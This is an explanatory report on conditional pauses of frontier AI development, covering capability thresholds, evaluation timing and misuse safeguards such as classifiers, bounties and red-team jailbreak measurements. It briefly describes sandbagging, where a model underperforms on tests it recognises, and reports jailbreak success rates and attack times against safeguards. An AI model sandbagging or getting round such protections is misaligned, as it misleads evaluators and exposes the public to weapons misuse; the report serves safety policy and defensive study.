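# Unmet safeguard and security requirements as triggers for pausing frontier AI

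## What it means to pause AI development until safeguards are in place

A safeguard-conditioned pause halts the release or further development of an artificial intelligence (AI) model when the model has reached a stated level of dangerous ability and its developer lacks the protections required at that level. The pause ends once those protections are in place.

AI companies wrote the first rules of this kind for themselves in 2023, with catastrophes in mind rather than everyday faults such as biased or false answers. Anthropic (2023), which makes the Claude models, described catastrophes as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that a model directly causes and that would not have happened without it. Most of the rules concern models that did not exist when the companies wrote them, so drafters have to describe abilities that nobody has yet observed, and defences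 against them, before either can be tested.

### Models, weights, training and deployment

The rules cover frontier models, which the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) defines as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models. Nearly all of them are large language models, which write text and computer code and can increasingly operate software for a user.

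A frontier AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights. During training, a developer runs enormous quantities of text through thousands of specialised chips, and a program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model predicts the text well. Shorter rounds of training on much smaller sets of examples, called fine-tuning, then get the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Deployment means putting the model to use. Its users may be the public, through a chat website or a programming interface, or the developer's own staff, which is called internal deployment. Because a company can train a model without releasing it, a rule can stop release while training continues.

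Anthropic's 2023 policy distinguished deployment risks from containment risks. Deployment risks come from people using the model, including people inside the company. Containment risks come from merely possessing it, since somebody might steal it. Misuse protections address deployment risks by training the model to refuse harmful requests, running classifiers (smaller programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous content), restricting access, and monitoring use. Weight security, which protects the model file against theft, addresses containment risks. Misuse protections depend on weight security because a thief who copies the file has the whole model and can fine-tune it. Anthropic thought it almost certain that someone could remove refusal training for less than 1% of what the model had cost to train.

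### The if-then commitment and its four parts

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the general form of the promise: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If necessary, the developer will delay deployment or development to have the mitigations in place in time. Karnofsky, who helped to work out the idea in 2023, discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and through her has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI. This matters more for his view of how well companies will keep such promises than for his definition of them.

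The promise comes apart into four pieces, and anyone who drafts one has to fill in all of them:

- The capability threshold is X, a description of an ability that would make a model dangerous if nothing else changed. Karnofsky's word for it is a tripwire.
- The required safeguards are Y, the protections that a developer must have for any model past the threshold.
- The halt is whatever the developer stops doing in the meantime, which may be release, training or both.
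- The condition that ends the halt is, in the simplest version, Y again: work resumes when the missing safeguards exist.

The halt depends on two separate facts, and either one alone triggers nothing.

| Has the model reached the capability threshold? | Are all the required safeguards in place? | Does the pause apply? |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes |

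The pause applies when a model has reached the threshold and at least one safeguard required there is missing. The developer can end it by putting all the required safeguards in place or by establishing that the model had not reached the threshold after all.

Anthropic's first policy set out when training had to pause and the two ways a pause could end. If a test suggested that a model was nearing the next danger level and the containment measures for that level were ready, staff had to make sure they were active before training continued. If the measures were not ready, the company had to pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model really was close to the next level, training could not resume until Anthropic had defined that level and built its containment measures. If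 a model had already passed the level during training, staff would lock down access to its weights at once, and the chief executive and the head of information security would meet to decide whether to delete them.

People who distrust the scheme tend to object to a particular row of the table. Under the first row, a developer with no special protections may keep training and selling its model, which is reassuring only if the tests would have caught a dangerous ability. Karnofsky conceded that it will probably never be possible to fully rule out that a given model has one. The third row deliberately allows a developer to sell a dangerous model as long as the safeguards hold. Anthropic wrote that it aimed to make the use of models at the higher levels safe rather than prohibit them, and that these models would probably also be the most useful.

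### An example: help with a biological weapon

The most common example in writing on the subject is a model that could coach a novice through making a biological weapon. Few people have the expertise to make one, and even fewer also want to. A model that could stand in for an expert adviser would remove part of the protection this scarcity provides.

Karnofsky drafted a tripwire that a model reaches if it can interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggested that this person might have a college education, no deep expertise in the field, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and that a "substantial" chance might be anything above 10%. He left open how much damage counts as catastrophic.

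Karnofsky requires one safeguard against misuse and one against theft. The developer may deploy the model only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined person from getting such advice out of it. This is difficult because users keep finding jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that lead a model to break its own rules, and Karnofsky described reliable refusal as an unsolved problem in 2024. The developer may also store the weights only where a terrorist or a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that published its weights would meet neither requirement, since anyone, including terrorists, could download them and remove the refusals.

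Karnofsky's rule is that a developer should not deploy or even store the model until it can meet these conditions. He expected that in practice this would mean pausing further development at the first warning signs. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) had earlier covered the same example. It was published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, under its former name, ARC Evals. In that version, the kind of halt depends on what is missing. If the developer cannot stop users from getting help with weapons, it must not deploy the model, even to its own staff. If it cannot protect the weights, it must secure them as well as it can and build no further models with such abilities until its security is good enough.

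Suppose a company's tests put a new model past the threshold. Its weights are secure, but a team of testers hired to attack the model gets past its refusals in an afternoon. Because one safeguard is missing, the company withholds the model from everyone. It trains better classifiers and tightens access, and the pause ends after the testers try again for weeks and fail. To end the pause, the company has to show only that people who want to misuse the model can neither get past its refusals nor steal it. It does not have to show that the model has become harmless, and the model still has the same knowledge of biology as before the pause.

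Whether a model meets a threshold of this kind can also change even if the model stays the same, because the threshold measures what the model adds to what people could already do. Karnofsky noted that tight enough controls on materials and DNA synthesis might make such weapons infeasible to build even with expert advice. Anthropic's first policy allowed a model to drop back a level if biological or cyber defences improved, or if the dangerous information became widely available from a source other than a rival company's model.

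### Origins, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels (ASL), modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities not yet of practical use. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed low-level autonomous abilities. The company did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

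In its announcement post, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's ability to make models more capable outpaced its ability to comply with the safety procedures. In the policy document, Anthropic explicitly "commits" to pausing and undertakes to manage its finances so that it could afford to. The company kept this commitment through several revisions and removed it when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

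METR published its general account a week after Anthropic's policy, which METR had helped develop. Under the design, development would halt if dangerous abilities appeared and otherwise continue. METR hoped this would appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. Some readers concluded that METR preferred conditional pauses to a general one. A month later, METR edited the page to clarify that it did not consider conditional pauses a substitute for regulation, or a good substitute for an immediate pause if the world could achieve one globally and reliably.

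OpenAI adopted the first version of its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023). It tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the model's capacity to act autonomously. In each, OpenAI would score a model low, medium, high or critical, once without safeguards and once with them. It would deploy a model only if its scores with safeguards were medium or below, and continue developing it only if they were high or below, except for work to make the model safer. Unlike Anthropic's approach, this combines capability and safeguards in one score, but the result is the same, since a model that scores high without safeguards can be deployed only if safeguards bring its score down to medium or below. OpenAI's second version sets two capability thresholds. High requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical requires them during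 development as well.

On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the United Kingdom and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. "In the extreme", the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds. In the UK government's announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Turing Prize winner Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models until companies can make them safe, and added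 that regulation would have to accompany it.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published frameworks, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which had theirs before Seoul, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Not all twelve frameworks contain the full if-then form. METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight, but not always in the same ones. It found all three in the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft, and none in that of Cohere, a Canadian developer that had signed at Seoul.

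### Other kinds of pause

Public debate about "pausing AI" mixes several proposals with different triggers. A fixed-period pause begins and ends on set dates, regardless of what models can do or what safeguards their developers have. A pause after an incident begins once something has gone wrong, even if the model involved is below every threshold. A limit on computing power caps the computation used in training, which is a rough proxy for ability, regardless of safeguards. A rule that stops all development until safety is proved requires developers to show that it is safe before they proceed, whereas an if-then commitment lets them proceed until their tests show danger.

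Supporters of the if-then form value its precision. The essay *RSPs are pauses done right* called the approach "evaluation-gated scaling" and criticized calls for a general pause as nebulous by comparison. The contrast with the last kind of pause weakens for the most capable models, however. METR wrote that a model able to cause human extinction or automate AI research would need protections far beyond anything available in 2023. Because these might take major and unpredictable advances in basic science, METR wrote, a policy might commit its developer to an indefinite pause. Anthropic likewise expected that ASL-4 might require methods of assurance that were still unsolved research problems. A developer at that level would have to stop for an unknown length of time, until someone worked out how to show that the model was safe.

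## Setting the capability threshold and testing for it

A pause of this kind can begin only after someone concludes that a model has reached the capability threshold. Whoever writes the threshold therefore has to describe an ability that a feasible test could detect, and the developer has to run that test early enough to act on the result.

### Which abilities deserve a threshold

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) sets out five conditions for a good capability threshold. A model with the capability should pose a plausible new danger to society. The protections needed to reduce that danger should be hard to build, because a developer can put easy ones in place as soon as the risk looks at all likely, without an elaborate promise. Without the protections, the potential damage should be very large; Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe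 costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion. The capability should be described specifically enough to design a test for it, and it should be one that models might gain fairly soon.

He counted damage after people had a chance to respond, which excludes some serious harms. A model that is very good at fraud might cause early losses, but banks would then spend more on detection, perhaps using the same kind of AI, and total losses might stay well below the catastrophic range. People would have much less chance to limit the damage from a released pathogen.

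OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) similarly sets thresholds only for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to realise with the tools of 2021, and either immediate in their effects or irremediable. Under these criteria, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which its first framework had covered. Karnofsky applied nearly the same conditions but kept a threshold for persuasion, measured in votes or other changes of behaviour per dollar spent.

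### Definitions in use, and their loose words

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are among the more detailed. They date from April 2025, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating an entire operation against "reasonably hardened" targets or by automatically finding and exploiting "operationally relevant" vulnerabilities. A model reaches Critical if, given tools, it can build working zero-day exploits, from minor to severe, against "many hardened real-world critical systems" with no human help. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. A model also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new attack strategies against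 hardened targets given only a general goal.

Most of the room for dispute is in the adjectives. "Reasonably hardened" might describe a company that installs its updates promptly or a bank with a full-time security team, and a model could break into the company but not the bank. OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many". *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement designating its model Astra as Critical, omitted severity levels and described a model that works "without a person guiding each step". That wording allows more human involvement than the framework's "without human intervention". The looser reading makes it easier to find that a model is Critical, so a developer under commercial pressure might prefer the stricter one.

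Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are usually defined by how much a model helps a particular kind of person. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it provides "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, to create a known threat. It reaches the Critical level if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. Google's 2024 framework, as Karnofsky quoted it, had a level for "significantly enabling a non-expert to develop known biothreats". Anthropic also has two levels, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones, and has kept adjusting the upper end. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and in May 2026 it revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

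"Meaningful", "significantly" and "substantially" do not specify how much help is meant. Karnofsky's figures for the novice's budget, time and chance of success are one attempt to quantify it.

The definitions also differ in what they compare the model with. OpenAI compares it with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Google compared it with "other means", which improve every year. With a moving baseline, a developer whose model is only a little more helpful than last year's could argue every year that the extra help is insignificant, even if the total improvement over the years were large. A fixed baseline avoids this, but evaluators have to reconstruct it. A trial in 2026 would need a comparison group that used only the tools of 2021.

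When a threshold is defined by a number, disputes shift to how to measure it. In February 2026, Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research referred to compressing two years of progress into one. This could mean doubling either the rate at which AI abilities improve or the productivity of researchers, and in April the company specified the rate. In August it reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, a newsletter article (Zinner, 2026), reports that METR, which had seen the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. It adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned the other way. The definition also requires a judgement about causes, since automation, rather than extra staff or computing power,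 must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

### From a definition to a test

OpenAI tests for its capability thresholds in two ways. Scalable evaluations are automated, and each has an "indicative threshold", a preset score that indicates a model may have reached the capability threshold. Deep dives take longer and check whether the automated tests measure the right thing. They can include human experts attacking the model, laboratory studies and work by outside evaluators. An internal group of senior staff then decides, using the scores and "holistic judgment", so no score triggers the rule by itself.

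Karnofsky pointed out that most tests are far easier than the dangerous task. Answering questions about biological weapons, for example, is much easier than coaching an amateur through making one. A model that fails an easy test is therefore probably far from the threshold, however the threshold is interpreted, but a model that passes might be just short of it or well beyond it.

Karnofsky's remedy was the limit eval, the hardest relevant test that somebody could run within a year or so. For biology, this might mean having the model guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test is too expensive to run on every model, but cheaper tests can check early for the abilities a model would need to pass it. If a model does well on the limit eval, evaluators have no harder test to turn to, and Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility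 that the model has reached the threshold.

### How much proof the rule requires

If a model passes every quick test but nobody has finished the hard one, whether the rule applies depends on the standard of proof.

| Evidence | Rule applies once the ability is shown | Rule applies once the ability cannot be ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Model fails the easy tests | No | No |
| Model passes the easy tests; no result from a hard one | No | Yes |
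| Model passes the hard test | Usually | Yes |

Precautionary activation means putting a threshold's safeguards in place as soon as the developer cannot rule out that a model has the capability, rather than waiting until somebody has demonstrated it. A shortage of good tests then favours safeguards, whereas it would favour release if the rule required a demonstration.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards without having established that the model had reached the capability threshold that requires them. Anthropic did not have to pause because the safeguards were ready. Preparing them had taken at least seven months, since its teams were already working on them when it published its plans in October 2024. In the month of the release, Anthropic also narrowed the security requirement slightly by excluding some insiders from the attackers that the safeguards had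 to withstand.

OpenAI followed in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and released it with corresponding safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could give a novice meaningful help. Its framework did not strictly require this. OpenAI commits to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, but it makes them a condition of release only for models that reach High. For Critical, a forecast that a model will reach the level is enough to make safeguards compulsory.

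Caution had little downside in both cases because each company had the safeguards, so a mistaken finding would not have delayed the product. Where the safeguards do not exist, the same standard requires work to stop because of doubt alone, and the developer has a strong incentive to call that doubt unreasonable.

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not a strong argument that the risk was high either. The company supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. It applied the safeguards anyway, but found that its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

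Precautionary activation also stops distinguishing between models once they all pass the available tests, because the developer can no longer rule out the capability for any of them. Anthropic was close to this point with Claude Opus 4.6, which it judged in February 2026 to be below its threshold for automating entry-level AI research. It wrote that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It had already set a simpler condition for one duty, requiring a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeds Claude Opus 4.5. Comparing a new model with a named older one is much easier than deciding whether it could replace a junior researcher, and drafters could use this kind of condition for other duties.

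A rule can also apply because of a forecast. On 10 November 2026, according to Zinner, Anthropic stated in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. In a document dated the day before, Anthropic said it believed its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because Anthropic's definition covers a doubling that it either observes or expects.

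The argument for acting on forecasts is that measurements of progress arrive late. Anthropic had admitted a week earlier that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration in its own development only afterwards. OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement has the same problem. One way for a model to reach it is to cause a generational improvement in about four weeks, a fifth of the time this took in 2024, "sustainably for several months". If "several" means three, OpenAI would have built about three new generations before it could confirm that the threshold had been met. OpenAI therefore added a leading indicator, a superhuman research agent.

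Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from its public account, and the prospectus did not specify the models, the amount of acceleration expected or the timing.

### Why testing starts below the threshold

A developer that starts to build safeguards on the day its model reaches the threshold will be late. Suppose that ability doubles every d months and that the safeguards take m months to build. During those m months ability grows by a factor of 2^(m/d). For the safeguards to be ready in time, work on them has to start at the warning line:

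warning line = threshold × 1 / 2^(m/d)

If ability doubles every four months (d = 4) and the safeguards take six months to build (m = 6), ability grows by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8, during construction. The warning line therefore belongs at about 35% of the threshold. A developer that waited until its model reached 70% would have about two months to do six months of work.

The formula assumes the developer notices as soon as a model crosses the warning line. If the developer tests every k months, a model may cross the day after a test and go unnoticed for almost k months, so the exponent becomes (m + k)/d. The table gives the warning line as a share of the threshold when ability doubles every four months.

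| Time to build the safeguards | Continuous testing | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 6 months | 35% | 21% | 13% |
| 12 months | 13% | 7% | 4% |

In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late and argued that the shorter interval made tests rushed and less thorough. That may well be true, but the longer interval lowers the warning line from 21% of the threshold to 13% for safeguards that take six months to build.

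The arithmetic requires a scale on which "half as much ability" has a clear meaning. Nobody has such a scale for coaching a novice through making a pathogen, so evaluators have to use a series of easier tasks and judge how far each one falls short of the real task. The arithmetic also assumes that ability grows steadily. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer of a sixfold increase in scale, but in 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer. Its techniques could not predict buffers with confidence. The company considered the risk minimal for the time being because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

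Later progress at OpenAI was less smooth. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki described an upgrade after which a model began to produce groundbreaking mathematical results, answering one long-standing question after another. A warning line at 35% gives no warning if a model jumps from 30% to 110% in one upgrade.

### How tests understate what a model can do

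Elicitation is the effort that testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy found that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as best-of-N (taking many answers and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (getting the model to reason step by step before it answers). The company thought the risk of substantial underestimation was low. However, weak elicitation reduces lead time. If ability doubles every four months, a test that draws out only half of a model's ability hides four months of progress. A developer that would rather not pause also has little commercial reason to test more thoroughly.

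OpenAI tries to get as much out of a model in testing as a capable attacker could. It tests the model at its highest settings, with refusals almost entirely removed and the best supporting software available, and it may also fine-tune the model if it plans to release the weights. It treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound" on capability, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A model that was below the threshold at release can therefore turn out to be above it months later with the same weights. OpenAI commits to reassessing its evaluations "as needed", which is weaker than a fixed date for retesting.

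Models may also behave differently when tested. Pachocki expects them to become more aware of when they are being evaluated. A model is sandbagging when it performs worse on a test than it would in real use. OpenAI plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or, failing that, to replace the test result with a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

Good tests can be too slow. Anthropic found that by the time a laboratory study was complete, more powerful models were available. If ability doubles every four months, a model tested in a six-month study will have about 35% of the ability of the newest model when the study ends.

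Tests can also come too late. OpenAI runs its automated suite on every covered model before deployment, but its Critical threshold imposes requirements during development, when a model may be months from release. OpenAI provides for testing a checkpoint during training only if its forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release. A rule that can stop training needs routine tests during training.

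### A single number as the threshold

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), Pachocki proposed avoiding some of these problems with limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text held back from its training. A lower score means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Models below 0.8 showed cybersecurity and mathematics abilities that he called transformative. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to go below a given score until their methods for understanding and monitoring models had reached a stated milestone.

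Such a limit does not depend on predicting which dangerous ability will come next. Pachocki wrote that it had not been clear in advance which abilities would appear at which score, and conceded that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones.

Pachocki acknowledged several weaknesses in the perplexity score, according to Mint's *Explained*. Developers use different data, which makes their scores hard to compare. Microsoft's AI chief raised the same objection, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. The score does not correspond to any task that people care about. Nobody knows how low it can go, and near the floor a small drop would represent a large gain in ability. Chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. This would be a serious loophole in a binding rule, since a developer could stay within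 the limit while making its model more dangerous through later training. Pachocki proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity, and he named no first limit or date. Eight days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI asked for safeguards to be demonstrated before each successive threshold and conceded that interpreting the results would take some judgement.

Perplexity is better suited to the warning line than to the threshold itself. A developer can measure it throughout training at little expense and without having to elicit the model's abilities. A sharp fall would be a reason to immediately run the slow, expensive tests of dangerous abilities.

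## Specifying the required protections against misuse

When a model reaches a misuse threshold, or its developer cannot rule out that it has, the developer needs protections in place before people may use the model. Whoever writes the rule has to define which protections are enough.

The best-documented attempt to specify these protections is the ASL-3 deployment standard, which Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reprints it in full. The standard requires the company to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question" and sets seven criteria for showing this. The company must map the ways an attacker could misuse the model, build several layers of defence, and have testers attack the system to show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to get consistent help. It must also fix weaknesses promptly, monitor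 how the defences perform, control exemptions for trusted users, and document that the model meets the same criteria on outside partners' systems.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes defences against an amateur trying to make a weapon, who it assumed would need dozens of answers over weeks or months because the work is long and prone to failure. On that assumption, one leaked answer would do little harm, and the main danger would be a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to most questions in a subject. The company admitted that an amateur might instead get a complete plan in one short session and carry it out offline, but it provisionally left that case out of its main analysis. Its protections are weaker if the case turns out to be common.

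### The layers of protection

**Trained refusals** are the first protection. They add little overhead because they are part of the model, and Anthropic already required them at ASL-2, the level below ASL-3. But they are weak. When Anthropic wrote the ASL-3 standard, almost anyone could find and use a universal jailbreak. As a possible supplement, OpenAI lists filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

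**Classifiers** check what goes into the model and what comes out. Anthropic wrote a description of prohibited uses, uses that might be legitimate but are relevant to weapons, and clearly harmless uses. It then generated artificial examples of each and trained language models on them to block the prohibited kind. In May 2025 these classifiers covered only biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that uses less computation. A small calculation on the model's internal signals screens every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to a full classifier. This design added only 3.5% as much computation as the previous generation of classifiers did.

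**Tiered access** is for people with a legitimate need for what the classifiers block, such as some biologists. Anthropic checks that an organisation is genuine, has basic security and has followed Anthropic's usage policy. It then turns off certain classifiers for that customer, keeps monitoring use, and can turn them back on. OpenAI's options include identity checks, limits on the number of requests, and release to gradually wider groups.

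**Monitoring** happens after the model has answered, so it can use slower and more accurate classifiers than a live conversation allows. OpenAI also proposes to monitor aggregate usage, which could reveal a project split across many harmless-looking conversations. Monitoring cannot undo an answer already given, and it covers only the data the company has kept. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had completed an internal study of how different data-retention policies could improve its safeguards.

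**Account enforcement** means banning users who are detected misusing a model or reporting them to the police. A ban achieves little if the person can register again, so OpenAI suggests measuring how many accounts testers can create without detection. It also suggests setting deadlines for staff to act on alerts.

**Rapid response** finds and repairs weaknesses in safeguards. Anthropic pays outsiders between $1,500 and $26,000 for reporting a universal jailbreak, and hires contractors to watch public forums and black markets for others. To test its repair method, it split about 16,000 prompts from earlier attacks into two halves by date. Retraining a classifier on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of attacks in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. Retraining took under an hour and evaluation another hour or two, but deploying the new classifier could take days. The company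 allowed weeks to months to fix a weakness in the basic design.

With these protections in place, Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on no more than 10 to 20% of days. Over a ten-week project, that could still mean seven to fourteen days. An attacker who saved up questions might get dozens answered in that time, although the company expected the answers to be somewhat degraded.

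### Three ways to write the requirement

A drafter can require a list of measures, an outcome, or a measured quantity. The ASL-3 standard combines the first two.

| Form | Example | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of measures | The developer must run classifiers, a bounty programme and account bans | Whether each measure exists | Whether the measures stop anyone |
| Outcome | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Whether the developer has written a justification | Whether the remaining risk is low enough |
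| Measured quantity | Skilled testers must need at least a stated number of hours to defeat the protections | Whether the result meets the number | Whether the testers resemble real attackers |

Lists of required safeguards go out of date. Anthropic's 2025 system had one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's answers, and a rule written then might have required both. Cunningham and colleagues later replaced the pair with a single classifier that judges each answer together with the question. It performed better, but it would have violated such a rule. OpenAI avoids this problem by calling its list of safeguards illustrative, but then nobody can hold the company to any item on it.

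OpenAI states its requirement as an outcome, that its safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It uses the same phrase in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European law. The company chooses how to measure each safeguard and what score counts as passing. The Preparedness Framework does not give these scores, so an outsider cannot tell from the framework whether a particular system would pass.

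"Robust" is just as open to interpretation. Anthropic considered whether it meant blocking every path to harm, or having defences that were 100% effective. It settled on "significant obstacles" to the most likely paths. It argued, persuasively, that the standard also requires quick repairs, which would be pointless if defences could never fail. It also argued that very strict measures would cost more than they were worth, which is harder to accept from the company that would bear the cost. Every outcome rule raises the question of who should make that judgement.

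Anthropic declined to set a numerical target because nobody has real-world statistics on weapons made with AI help. This is a good reason not to set a number for the remaining risk of catastrophe, but a much weaker reason not to set one for the effort needed to defeat the protections, which testers can observe directly. The harder problem is that the right number of hours of effort to require depends on the other layers of protection. Protections that testers can defeat in 30 hours but that take a day to repair may be safer than protections that last 60 hours and take a month to repair.

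A rule can cover both by limiting the share of time during which a working jailbreak is public. If people take B days on average to find a new one after each repair, and a repair takes R days, then:

share of time exposed = R / (B + R)

A company that needs five days for a repair stays within 10% only if the next jailbreak takes at least 45 days to appear. If repairs take ten days and the 45-day gap stays the same, the share rises to 18%. The formula assumes that the company learns of each jailbreak as soon as it becomes public, and leaves out jailbreaks that attackers keep secret.

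### What testers have measured

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) described a prototype that resisted attack but refused too many harmless requests. The company had invited 405 people to attack it, and none found a universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours. Anthropic then challenged the public to get a system built by a similar method to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, with feedback on each answer. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four got past them on all eight. These four needed at least 33 hours each and 50 on average.

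Neither result came from the system that Anthropic released with Claude Opus 4. The released classifiers were smaller and had a lower target for false refusals, and the company acknowledged that they might be less robust. Anthropic also tested the release candidate on a stored set of attacks that had worked on an early version. The candidate blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the thousands of hours of testing. Because the test used old attacks, it didn't measure how well either system would block new ones.

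Cunningham and colleagues compared four safeguard designs by paying outsiders for successful attacks. They counted a weakness as high-risk if exploiting it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Weaknesses per million attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
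| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first stage added | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The production version did best, but its lead over the previous generation is based on finding only one weakness in about 1,736 hours of attack. If it were no better than the previous generation, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and payments partway through the series.

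The paper reports that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production version, meaning one that got answers to all eight questions at half detail. Elsewhere it defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the questions. The single high-risk weakness got answers to six or seven of the eight, so it would count under that definition. A rule that forbids release while a universal jailbreak exists could therefore permit or block the same system, depending on which definition it uses.

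Participants in the bounty programme may also miss what specialists find. None of them got the two-stage system to answer all eight questions at half detail, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Government testers have had more success than the bounty hunters. The UK AI Security Institute works with frontier AI developers to attack their models' safeguards before and after release. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, records a universal jailbreak for every system the institute had tested. However, these attacks now take more effort. An expert used a publicly known weakness to defeat one model's protections against biological misuse in 10 minutes. For a second model, released six months later, the same task took more than seven hours and required a new technique.

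Protection varied widely by type of misuse and by company. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies (2025) reported that getting past one model's protections took about five hours for biological requests and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Between companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A requirement should therefore name the kind of misuse it covers, since a developer could otherwise report results only for its best-defended subject. Davies attributed the gains in protection to companies' investment in defences, because more capable models were only slightly harder to attack. In a public competition, a model's score on a standard science test accounted for about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack.

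Davies called hours of effort "a pretty rough metric". Seven hours by a government specialist and 30 hours by a bounty hunter aren't directly comparable, because the two have different knowledge and tools. A rule that uses hours has to specify the testers' experience, the questions, the level of detail that counts as a success, and the version of the system under test, which should be the one the public will use.

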